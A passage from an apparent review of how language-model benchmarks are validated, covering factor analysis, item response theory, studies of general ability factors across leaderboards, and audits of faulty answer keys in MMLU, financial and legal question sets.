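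The correlation does not depend on the size of the gap between the halves. All four models score at least 15 points lower on application, but the correlation would be the same if they scored 15 points higher.

### Factors and loadings

Factor analysis models the correlations among many tests using a few unobserved quantities, called factors. The simplest version has one factor. A test's loading is its correlation with that factor, and in this version the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings.

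Suppose three invented legal tests have these correlations across a group of models: 0.72 between recall and understanding, 0.63 between recall and application, and 0.56 between understanding and application. The loading for recall is

√(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9

The same method gives 0.8 for understanding and 0.7 for application. Multiplying the loadings in pairs reproduces the three correlations. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains. The shares here are 81%, 64% and 49%, which average 65%.

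A general factor is a single factor that accounts for most of the differences between models across many tests. The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise together. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in human test batteries. That figure comes from principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance.

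A general factor is a statistical summary and doesn't have to correspond to any single mechanism. Models' scores may rise together because the models share training data, because newer ones are better at everything, or because the tests overlap.

### What separate abilities would look like

The three-test example can't show whether one factor is enough, because some choice of three loadings will nearly always match the three correlations. With four tests, four loadings have to match six correlations, so a one-factor explanation can fail.

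Suppose two teams each build a recall test and an application test for the same area of law. The table shows two possible results.

| Pair of tests | Correlation with one ability | Correlation with two abilities |
|---|---|---|
| The two recall tests | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| The two application tests | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Any recall test with any application test | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The last column has both the convergent and the discriminant result a designer would hope for, because tests agree more closely within a category than across categories. No set of four loadings can produce these numbers. In the middle column, the two recall tests also agree fairly well even though the categories are meaningless, so convergence alone isn't enough.

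The same correlations can be used to estimate how closely the two abilities themselves are related. Test scores contain noise, so even two tests of the same ability don't correlate perfectly. Dividing the correlation between categories (0.64) by the correlation within them (0.85) corrects for this and gives an estimate of 0.75.

Correcting for measurement error makes MathBench's theory and application scores look even more like measures of a single ability. If a second theory test and a second application test each correlated at 0.97 with the originals, the observed correlation of 0.96 between theory and application would rise to 0.96/0.97, or 0.99. A rough discriminant check is to see whether MathBench's high-school theory scores agree more with its college theory scores than with its high-school application scores.

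### Item response theory

Item response theory does a similar job with individual answers instead of average scores. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Ability has no natural unit, but researchers often scale it so that most models fall between −2 and 2.

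*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) reports that the median item has a discrimination of about 1.5 and a difficulty of about 0.4. A model with an ability of 0.4 would have a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 82% for a model one unit stronger and falls to 18% for a model one unit weaker. If the discrimination were only 0.3, the chances would be 57% and 43%, and the item would do little to distinguish the stronger model from the weaker one.

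Researchers can test a taxonomy by fitting a statistical model that estimates a separate ability for each language model in each category and assumes that performance on an item depends only on the ability for that item's category. They then estimate how closely the abilities correlate and check whether this statistical model predicts held-out answers better than one with a single ability per language model.

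Federiakin (2025) explains in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that analysing individual benchmark items is difficult in practice because there are far more items than models to test, and each item adds at least one unknown to the calculation. The paper therefore analyses the average score on each benchmark of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Averaging makes the calculation manageable but hides whether the items within a benchmark measure the same ability.

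### One factor across many benchmarks

The first studies disagreed about the number of factors. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed HELM results for 29 models on 27 tasks, a small sample of models for so many tasks. It found three factors, which Burnell, Hao and colleagues interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used 591 models and 12 benchmarks. It found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance, but Ilić and Gignac thought this factor was better described as achievement than as intelligence.

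*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a similar result from the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variance overall. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so it explained at least 58% of the variance in each one.

The percentage depends on which models and tests the researchers include, and it will be higher for a sample that mixes very weak and very strong models. The rise from 66% to 75% therefore does not show that the models changed.

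The choice of tests matters just as much. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave models Raven's matrices, a test in which the solver completes a pattern of shapes. Scores on the image version hardly correlated with the average of 11 standard benchmarks (0.09), but correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another abstract visual puzzle test. A taxonomy needs this combination of convergent and discriminant results. But the second correlation covers only six models, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99.

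### Did the general factor weaken?

Krakauer grouped models into four periods by release date and analysed their scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The study's title refers to a rise and fall in the share of variance that the first component explains.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
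| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that these models excel at deep search, as in competition mathematics, and that other models excel at broad recall.

There is little evidence for this. The last period has four models, and four models can differ in at most three independent ways. Even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, random scores would give a first component that explained between 50% and 71% of the variance on average. When Krakauer added the models to the sample one at a time, the first component's share of the variance never fell below 90%. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%.

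Saturation could also lower correlations, because the small differences that remain between models near the maximum score are mostly noise.

Krakauer added a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and looked for smaller groups of benchmarks by removing the first component and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a sign of specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one. But the arithmetic nearly guarantees this result. When five tests have almost equal weights in the component, their remainders must roughly cancel out, so the average correlation has to be about −0.25.

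The two clearly positive correlations were between MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.59) and between GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). Krakauer labels the first pair reasoning and the second execution. The split could equally reflect difficulty, since models that score near the ceiling on the easier second pair can still differ on the first. The correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond also fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third.

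### Model size as a common cause

Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so two categories can correlate strongly even if they require different abilities. Suppose two category scores correlate at 0.90, and each also correlates at 0.90 with the logarithm of model size. Among models of the same size, the correlation would be

(0.90 − 0.90 × 0.90) / (1 − 0.90²) = 0.47

Kearns argues that ordinary factor analysis has this problem, and that the general factor it finds in benchmark scores is often a stand-in for model size. Another approach predicts scores from size or from components of other scores, but has the opposite problem of ignoring measurement error. In Kearns's model, which combines the two approaches, size influences a set of abilities, and those abilities influence the scores, with some error.

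This model fitted results from the Open LLM Leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did after Kearns adjusted for its complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original data more accurately than the size-based approach did, which makes it less likely that the remaining abilities are just patterns in the original data.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, reached a compatible result using more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard, tested on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They checked it by predicting which held-back answers were correct, and measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly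 chosen wrong one. The general factor alone reached 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and adding the benchmark factors raised this to 0.95.

The general factor was closely related to model size, rising by 1.05 on its scale with each tenfold increase in the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values). The factor specific to MMLU-Pro rose by 0.52, and the other five changed by between −0.08 and 0.13. Larger models therefore did better on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, for instance, almost entirely because they were better in general.

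A benchmark's own factor may reflect the format of the questions or the way they are marked, so it isn't necessarily a distinct ability. When Hardy and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random, the more flexible factor structures still fitted well. They conclude that benchmark labels explain only part of the variation that the general factor leaves unexplained.

Removing the effect of model size also changes the question being tested. This adjustment makes sense for someone who wants to know whether training in one skill improves another. But someone choosing between a small model and a large one needs to know which is better at each kind of task. If the large one is better at all of them, the reason doesn't affect the choice.

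### Subject labels in Humanity's Last Exam

Studies of individual answers can test a suite's labels more directly. Sharma and colleagues examined the eight subject categories of Humanity's Last Exam, including mathematics, chemistry and engineering. They gave 37 models the 513 multiple-choice questions that need no images, and kept the 29 models with nearly complete results. They then excluded the 85 questions that all 29 models got wrong, which left 428 for the analysis.

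One study described each question by which models got it right, then reduced these patterns to three principal components. If chemistry questions depended on an ability specific to chemistry, the same models would tend to get them right, and the questions would cluster together. But subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the three components.

To interpret this figure, Sharma and colleagues simulated hundreds of datasets in which each model had a single ability. The labels still explained 3.1% on average, by chance. The figure from the real data would have had to exceed 4.2% to count as evidence of separate abilities. They also simulated models with two or three abilities, each covering a group of subjects. The test detected these abilities in 79% of the datasets when they correlated at 0.8, but usually missed them when they correlated at 0.9.

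A second test led to the same conclusion. With the effect of general ability removed, answers to questions in the same subject were hardly more alike than answers to questions in different subjects.

Sharma and colleagues got a conflicting third result when they ranked the models separately in each subject and compared the rankings. The median rank correlation between subjects was 0.43. It would be about 0.68 if the subjects measured a single ability, and only 0.6% of the simulations that assumed a single ability produced a median as low as 0.43. Abilities that correlate at 0.5 or 0.6 would typically produce a median near 0.43, but the first test should almost always have detected abilities that distinct, and it did not.

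The paper doesn't resolve the conflict. Its simulations covered only two ways of grouping the subjects, so simulating eight slightly different abilities might give different results. The safest conclusion is that the labels don't correspond to clearly separate abilities, but that a model's rank in one subject still doesn't reliably predict its rank in another.

The exam was also poor at separating the strongest models. An item is most informative about models that have about a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and few of the useful items were at that difficulty for the top two or three models. A test that barely separates the best models is unlikely to show that they have different strengths.

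### The designers' own groups in MMLU

MMLU has enough items and public results for a much larger test. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to all 14,042 test items. They kept the designers' STEM group, with 19 subjects and 3,153 items, and combined the other 38 subjects into a second group. The grouping is much older than the analysis, so they couldn't have chosen it to fit the results.

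They then estimated two abilities for each model, one for STEM and one for everything else. The two abilities correlated at 0.965. A separate check, which compared random halves of the items and corrected for noise, gave 0.977.

The correlation is very high, but Paquin and Jain were confident that it was below 1. They held back about 704,000 answers and found that a statistical model with two abilities predicted them better than a model with one. The improvement was far too consistent to be due to chance, but on average the two-ability model gave the actual answers a probability only about 0.035% higher in relative terms.

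Ranking models by STEM score instead of total score changed the top 50 no more than ranking them by an arbitrary group of subjects would have. Of the 50 best models by total score, 11 (22%) were outside the top 50 on STEM. The paper presents this as the drawback of choosing a STEM model by its total score, but a ranking based on fewer items is noisier. Random sets of 3,153 items displaced 14.4% of the top 50, and random sets of whole subjects displaced 22.4%.

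Paquin and Jain also conclude that MMLU mainly measures the retrieval of facts, but this goes well beyond their evidence from the two abilities. They acknowledge that college biology, a STEM subject, requires a lot of recall, while formal logic is outside STEM, so the correlation between the STEM and non-STEM groups is not the correlation between reasoning and memory. Their other evidence comes from nine features of the questions' wording, such as sentence structure and rare words, which together explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty. Under their strictest test, only the density of names clearly had a different effect in the two groups.

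### Thirty-five abilities in mathematics

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) claim to find far more detail, describing a model's mathematical ability with 35 separate scores. Some cover knowledge, such as algebra or geometry, and others cover mental processes adapted from Bloom's taxonomy, such as solving problems in several steps. A language model labelled each benchmark question with the abilities it requires. Experts reviewed the full list of abilities and a tenth of the labels.

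Zhang and colleagues estimated these profiles for 41 models and used them to predict answers to new questions. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.89 for new questions from the same benchmark, and between 0.77 and 0.86 for questions from a different benchmark. A version with a single ability had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing.

This comparison is weak evidence for separate abilities. New questions all received the same difficulty and discrimination, so the one-ability version gave each language model the same predicted chance of success on every question. Its AUC therefore had to be 0.50. The 35-ability version could use the labels to distinguish questions, and some of its success may come from learning that certain topics are hard for every language model. A fairer test would be to predict one language model's answers from another's profile. If those predictions were almost as good as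 the ones from its own profile, the profiles would mostly reflect how hard the questions are.

The profiles were fairly consistent across benchmarks. For the 19 abilities with enough questions in all three benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.66. This is a convergent result, but a general factor would also produce it, because a model that is good at mathematics will score well on algebra on every benchmark. The main results don't include the discriminant comparison of whether algebra scores on one benchmark correlate more strongly with algebra scores on another than with geometry scores.

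### Related models and close rivals

In nearly all these studies, the number of independent models is smaller than the total. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are altered copies of a few base models. Paquin and Jain found that their 1,000 models came from only 50 combinations of model family and size. If MathBench's 29 models amounted to ten independent ones, the 95% confidence interval for its correlation of 0.96 would widen to roughly 0.83 to 0.99.

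A high correlation across all models can also hide differences between close rivals. Suppose models' general strength has a standard deviation of 20 points, and each category adds its own variation of 5 points. The correlation between two categories would be

20² / (20² + 5²) = 0.94

For a shortlist of similar models whose general strength varies by only 4 points, the same formula gives 4²/(4² + 5²), or 0.39. The category scores would add little when ranking every model on the market but would be very useful for choosing from the shortlist. Paquin and Jain found a few models with unusually uneven category scores, such as Qwen2-72B, which was much stronger on STEM than on the rest of MMLU.

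Categories can be useful for diagnosis even if they never change a ranking. If every model scores 30 points lower on applying a statute than on reciting it, the two sets of scores may be perfectly correlated, but a law firm would still want to know where to concentrate its checking. A developer can also use category scores to see what a change in training did. Hardy and colleagues found that models set up for chat scored much higher on the factor specific to following instructions but lower on the factor specific to a benchmark of reasoning about stories, a difference that a total score would have partly hidden.

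None of these studies analyses the categories of LawBench, LegalBench or BizBench. LawBench might not meet even the convergent requirement, that scores on tasks in the same category correlate, because Wisdom-Interrogatory scored so differently on LawBench's two memorisation tasks.

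## Reviews of benchmark papers and checks of their questions

Researchers read many benchmark papers side by side to check whether the designers defined their categories clearly, and they work through the questions again to check whether the answer keys are right. Correlations between scores can't reveal unclear definitions or wrong keys.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. They then used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. To be included, a paper had to introduce a new benchmark or substantially change an old one, and report how language models did on it.

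One main reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. For a random 46 papers the team did the review twice, and agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what random answers would give and 1 is perfect agreement. If reviewers give the same answer in a share *A* of cases, and a question has *q* possible answers, the measure is

κ = (*A* − 1/*q*) / (1 − 1/*q*)

A value of 0.524 means that two reviewers agreed 76% of the time on a yes-or-no question, or 64% of the time on a question with four possible answers. This agreement is only moderate, so the percentages below are less precise than their decimals suggest.

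Most of the benchmarks (78.2%) define the ability they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Multiplying the shares, only about 41% of all the benchmarks have a definition that most researchers would accept. (A later passage of the paper applies the 47.8% to all benchmarks, which would be a different claim.)

The review also found that 61.2% of benchmarks treat the ability they measure as a composite of several others. These are the benchmarks that need a taxonomy, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately. But only 16.0% of benchmarks use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Leaving these out is a bigger problem for category scores than for total scores, because each category has fewer items.

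The review covers only leading conferences, so it omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review and benchmarks published in specialist venues. This gap could matter for law and finance.

### The checklist applied to three suites

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the ability being tested, measure only that ability, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models with statistical methods, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures something that matters.

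The table applies the first seven to LawBench, BizBench and MathBench. The verdicts are based on the facts in earlier sections and are not the reviewers' own.

| Recommendation | LawBench | BizBench | MathBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the ability and its parts | Partly: it names three levels, but some tasks fit several | Mostly: it names three skills, but program synthesis mixes finance with reading tables | Mostly: anyone with a syllabus can check the stages |
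| Measure only that ability | No: unreadable answers lose marks, and metrics differ between levels | Partly: code removes arithmetic slips but requires Python | Partly: rotating options stops lucky letters, but the format changes after primary school |
| Choose representative items | Partly: tasks follow a judge's work, but most items come from existing datasets | Partly: it uses real company filings, but 36 of its 50 formulas belong to four groups | Partly: it covers every stage, but some topics have very few items |
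| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Partly: it names its sources but marks prison terms more leniently than the original competition | Partly: it says which sets it converted but kept many faulty questions | Partly: it gives the share from open datasets but counts altered GSM8K problems as its own |
| Prepare for contamination | Partly: the designers flagged one suspicious score afterwards | Partly: SEC-Num is new, but over half of FinKnow comes from MMLU | Partly: it changed the numbers in some GSM8K problems |
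| Compare models statistically | Weak: 500 items per task, but no standard errors for small differences | Weak: FinCode's 121 items leave a margin of almost 9 points each way | Weak: 300 items per stage leave a margin of up to 6 points each way |
| Analyse errors | Partly: it counts unreadable answers and describes invented statutes | Partly: it covers all of GPT-4's FinCode errors but not its errors on the other code tasks | Mostly: it covers seven models, though the causes are hard to tell apart |

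The second row matters most for a taxonomy, because better definitions and larger samples can't make up for differences in format or metric. A suite could also follow every statistical recommendation and still report precise scores for meaningless categories.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as a worked example and judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics questions. They have more reservations about extending the claim from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". LawBench's "understanding" label could be overextended in the same way, since one of its tasks only requires a model to identify who borrowed the money.

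### Placing benchmarks on Bloom's levels

Other researchers have sorted existing benchmarks by the mental process they require. *From Remembering to Metacognition*, by Zhang, Ying and colleagues, uses both dimensions of the revised Bloom's taxonomy and finds that most popular benchmarks concentrate on remembering and understanding, with very little on creating or metacognition. Huber and Niklaus also placed existing benchmarks on Bloom's levels but did not find that most belonged to the two lowest levels.

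The two teams may have chosen different benchmarks, but they could also disagree about the same one. Solving a GSM8K problem normally requires understanding a short story and applying arithmetic, but a model trained on that problem only has to recall the answer.

A benchmark can also cover every level with only one task at some of them. *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 tasks from the software company Atlassian into all six levels, with five tasks under "understand", four under "apply", and one each under "analyse", "evaluate" and "create". The whole "evaluate" score depends on how well a model rates the quality of 265 search queries. Detecting invented statements in answers about the company's software counts as "analyse" and detecting toxic statements in a chatbot's answers counts as "understand", but those two labels could easily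 be swapped.

### Categories drawn from 13,427 papers

A taxonomy can also start from what benchmark designers say they measure. *RepBench* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,896 such statements from 13,427 benchmark papers and merged them into 9,576 distinct concepts. A program grouped concepts with similar meanings, and a language model reviewed the groups. This produced 182 categories in 13 families, including reasoning, coding, and safety and robustness.

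A review of benchmark papers is good evidence of what the field pays attention to and what it calls things. A designer could use it to find neglected abilities, but it can't show whether the tests measure the abilities described in the papers. Two suites described as testing "legal reasoning" will probably end up in the same category, even if one asks for article numbers and the other for written arguments. One example listed under formal mathematical reasoning is a word problem about how many workers it takes to paint some houses.

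Li and colleagues built the taxonomy to study models' internal activity. They recorded this activity in 12 models as the models processed questions from 94 of the categories, then grouped the categories by how similar the activity was. These groups hardly matched the 13 families, with agreement between 0.05 and 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Mathematical, coding and multilingual tasks were often separate from the rest, while reasoning, factuality, social and safety tasks were mixed together.

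For the other result, they split each category's benchmarks into two halves and tried to match each half with its partner among the 94, using only the internal activity. This worked 12.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for random groupings, but simply comparing words and word pairs worked 10.1% of the time. Benchmarks that claim to measure the same ability have something in common, but much of it may be vocabulary.

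*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 283 benchmarks into three groups: general, domain-specific and target-specific, which includes safety. It files HELM and BIG-Bench under language skills, although both suites also test knowledge and reasoning. Three groups may suit a reader looking for a legal benchmark and 182 may suit one looking for gaps, but neither number is an estimate of how many abilities models have.

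### Faulty questions in MMLU

Even a well-chosen category gives a misleading score if its answer keys are wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts decided whether each question and its options were clearly worded, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the key listed that option. They also found the question's original source where possible.

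"Are We Done with MMLU?" weights subjects by size and estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions have some fault, but only 1.42% have a wrong answer key in the strict sense. The rates vary a lot between subjects.

| Faults per 100 questions | Unclear wording or options | No correct option | Several correct options | Wrong key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 5 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 18 |
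| Business ethics | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Professional accounting | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| High school microeconomics | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Abstract algebra | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| College mathematics | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

MMLU's law questions assume American law without saying so. Gema and colleagues add that its accounting questions also assume American practice and may go out of date. BizBench's FinKnow task borrowed questions from MMLU and has probably inherited some of these faults.

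Some models did at least as well on the faulty professional law questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the answer key. However, 11 of the 18 faulty questions have several correct options, including the one in the key, so a model could also have chosen that option through ordinary legal knowledge.

They also report that removing faulty questions changes model rankings. On professional law, Qwen2-72B rose from tenth to second and GPT-4 fell from second to sixth. But only 82 sound questions remained, so each score has a standard error of about 5 points, and chance could easily produce shifts like these.

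In one of their examples, GPT-4's score on human sexuality reportedly fell from 91% to 43% after the removal of 17 faulty questions. The removal alone can't explain the drop. If GPT-4 got 91 of 100 questions right, it must have got at least 74 of the remaining 83 right, which is 89%. Something else must have differed between the two scores, perhaps how a program read the answers.

### Inherited errors in financial questions

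Tang and colleagues built FinanceReasoning from four existing sets of financial questions, three of them from BizBench. They found faults in the questions and changed 208 of the 1,330, or 15.6%. Eight graduate students did most of the checking, with two students on each question, and two qualified financial analysts settled disagreements.

| Set | Questions | Answers corrected | Ambiguities removed | Total changed |
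|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 795 | 55 (6.9%) | 58 (7.3%) | 113 (14.2%) |
| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 19 (6.6%) | 9 (3.1%) | 28 (9.7%) |
| FinCode | 47 | 6 (12.8%) | 1 (2.1%) | 7 (14.9%) |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 15 (7.5%) | 45 (22.5%) | 60 (30.0%) |

An ambiguous question might ask for "the range of" some values. One reader would answer 70.18–81.05 and another would subtract and answer 10.87.

These corrections explain only part of the rise in scores on the revised sets. DeepSeek-R1 gained 26.5 points on CodeFinQA, but Tang and colleagues changed only 14.2% of the questions, which could add at most 14.2 points. The remaining gain of at least 12 points most likely came from the new rules on units, signs and percentage formats.

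### How wrong keys cap a score

Suppose a share *e* of a category's keys is wrong, and a model would get a share *p* of the questions right if every key were correct. If the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key, and the bad keys are no more common on easy questions than on hard ones, its score is

*p*(1 − *e*)

A model that makes no mistakes therefore scores 1 − *e*. The table uses the error rates above.

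| Questions | Wrong keys | Score of a perfect model | Score of a model that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.4% | 98.6 | 78.9 |
| CodeTAT-QA | 6.6% | 93.4 | 74.7 |
| CodeFinQA | 6.9% | 93.1 | 74.5 |
| FinCode | 12.8% | 87.2 | 69.8 |

GPT-4's score of 90.6 on BizBench's CodeTAT-QA was therefore close to the maximum. Dividing it by 0.934 gives an estimated true accuracy of 97%. Correcting its FinCode score in the same way raises it from 63.6 to about 73. The gap between the two tasks shrinks from 27 points to 24, so wrong answer keys account for very little of it.

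Wrong answer keys make more difference to the error analysis. BizBench attributes 37 of GPT-4's 44 FinCode errors to gaps in financial knowledge and none to a wrong key. If 12.8% of all 121 FinCode keys were wrong, about 15 questions would be affected, and GPT-4 would have answered about 11 of those correctly but been marked wrong. A quarter of its recorded errors might then be right answers. This estimate is rough, because six corrections out of 47 are compatible with an error rate from 6% to 25%, and those 47 questions may not be typical.

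Other faults also lower the maximum score. In MMLU's professional law sample, two answer keys are wrong and 11 questions have several correct options. If each of those 11 has two correct options, an expert who picks between them at random will match the key on about half of them and score about 92.5 overall, even if the unclear questions cause no errors. The same calculation for college mathematics gives 100, so a perfect model would seem about 7.5 points worse at law than at mathematics.

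MathBench's circular evaluation would worsen the problem of questions with two correct options. A model that chose at random between the two correct options in each version would have only a 1/16 chance of matching the key in all four.

Wrong answer keys can also hide real failures, because people may assume that a model scoring 95% on an easy test missed only bad questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised questions from 15 popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity. The leading models of early 2025 still failed some elementary word problems.

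### Audits of mathematical and legal questions

Mathematical benchmarks can have much higher error rates than MMLU. *OptiMind* (2025) reports faults in 50% of the test items in IndustryOR and 41% of those in OptMATH, two sets of problems in which a model must turn a practical situation into an optimisation problem. Some of the faulty items lacked necessary data, and others had no possible solution. Specialists spent a month cleaning these sets and a third one, going over each four times.

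A checked benchmark can still contain errors. *The Missing Primitive* (2026) took 200 problems from a verified version of Humanity's Last Exam. Experts rejected 18 as unsuitable and found wrong official answers in 15 of the remaining 182. Correcting those official answers changed the grades of 11 of the strongest model's responses from wrong to right, which raised its score by 6 points.

Errors also spread when designers borrow questions from older benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces faulty labels in newer benchmarks back to GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, sometimes across many variants of one question. MathBench includes versions of GSM8K problems, which are therefore worth checking for inherited errors.

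AI has become useful for finding errors in benchmarks. In 2024, Gema and colleagues asked four models to identify faulty professional law questions, and the best F1 score was 32%. By 2026, AI reviews were finding mistakes that specialists had missed. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that people had translated into a formal language and reviewed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra then found mistakes in 11 of the translations and missing assumptions in seven of the original papers.

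Using a model to check a benchmark's answers can also favour that model. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a set of mathematics questions whose authors corrected four answers during testing, three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. The authors presumably agreed that the model was right. But if people recheck an answer only when a strong model disagrees with it, they will miss mistakes that the model shares, and the corrections will help that model more than others.

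The recent legal audits focus more on what a correct answer proves than on errors in the answer keys. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) examines tasks whose labels come from records courts publish with their decisions. Sometimes the text the model reads already contains the label, so a high score may only show that the model found it. The paper recommends a keyword search that uses no model, followed by a second test with the label names removed. Both checks would suit LawBench's charge and article tasks, because the sample prompts reveal much of the answer.

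*Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) compares four models' answers to Taiwan's bar examination with the legal provisions they cite. Models often chose the correct option but cited the wrong provision, and also cited the right provision but chose a wrong option. A score for correct options therefore can't replace a measure of whether models know the governing law. The paper recommends reporting both, along with how often they coincide.

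The programs that mark answers also need checking. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an earlier report of a fault in how LegalBench answers were read, and rescores the answers to measure the fault's effect.

### Coverage instead of size

Checking every question takes a lot of work, which is one argument for smaller benchmarks. In *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that designers of specialised benchmarks rely too much on collecting more questions. Their method, COMP-COMP, aims to cover the whole field (comprehensiveness) with little repetition (compactness).

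The method first turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. It then estimates how densely the source material and the questions fill each region of this space. Where there is much more material than questions, a program writes new questions. The method adds new source material only if its distribution differs enough from that of the existing material.

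Chen and colleagues used this method to build PolyBench, which has 24,883 questions about one university's staff, courses and departments. It also sorts the questions by cognitive level, but their format changes with the level.

| Level | Format | Questions | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Yes or no | 7,000 | 69.4 (accuracy) |
| Understanding | One correct option | 7,000 | 56.8 (accuracy) |
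| Understanding | Several correct options | 1,000 | 61.3 (F1) |
| Application | Several correct options | 4,496 | 65.2 (F1) |
| Creation | Open answer | 5,387 | 29.1 (text overlap) |

GPT-4 seems much better at memorisation than at single-answer understanding questions, but after correcting for guessing, its scores are about 39% for memorisation and 42% for understanding (if the understanding questions have four options). Covering a field evenly does not fix this difference in question format.

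The evidence for compactness is mixed. In one test, Chen and colleagues cut a pool of 24,591 questions to 424, and five models still ranked in the same order. This result is encouraging, but two of the models were far weaker than the other three, so part of the order was easy to preserve.

They also cut four existing medical and financial sets, using a single small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They reduced MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 1,273 questions to 28, and accuracy rose from 68.4% to 78.6%. A higher score doesn't show that the smaller set is a better test, though they present it as a success. With 28 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 90%, so the rise could be due to chance. On FinanceBench, the model got only one of the 150 original questions right, which is too few to show anything about the smaller versions. It would be better to check whether many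 models rank in the same order on the small set as on the full one.

Removing similar questions could also discard some of the most useful ones. "Was six weeks' notice enough?" and "Was ten weeks' notice enough?" are almost identical in meaning, but if the law requires two months, they have opposite answers. A model that always says no gets only one right, so a model that gets both right has probably compared the periods.

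Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits closed fields with a stable body of knowledge and is harder to apply to fast-changing ones. Grade-school mathematics is closed and stable, but law is less so because legislatures amend statutes and courts reinterpret them. A compact set of legal questions would therefore need regular rechecking.

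## Comparisons with professional work

Most of the benchmarks in earlier sections break professional work into small questions. Some designers instead give a model a whole piece of work, such as a client memo or a company valuation, and compare the result with what a professional would accept or produce. They sort the tasks by job rather than by mental operation.

### Categories from the labour market

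Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, sorted tasks by occupation. In each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of American GDP, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified as digital at least 60% of its tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The final list had 44 occupations.

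The analyst, trader and consultant questions from Hao and colleagues are a simple case of sorting by occupation. Other suites sort tasks by deliverable. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used categories such as 3D animation and presentation design from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They found O*NET less suited to freelance work. A suite can also follow the workflows of a single field, as the spreadsheet benchmark below does with valuations and debt schedules.

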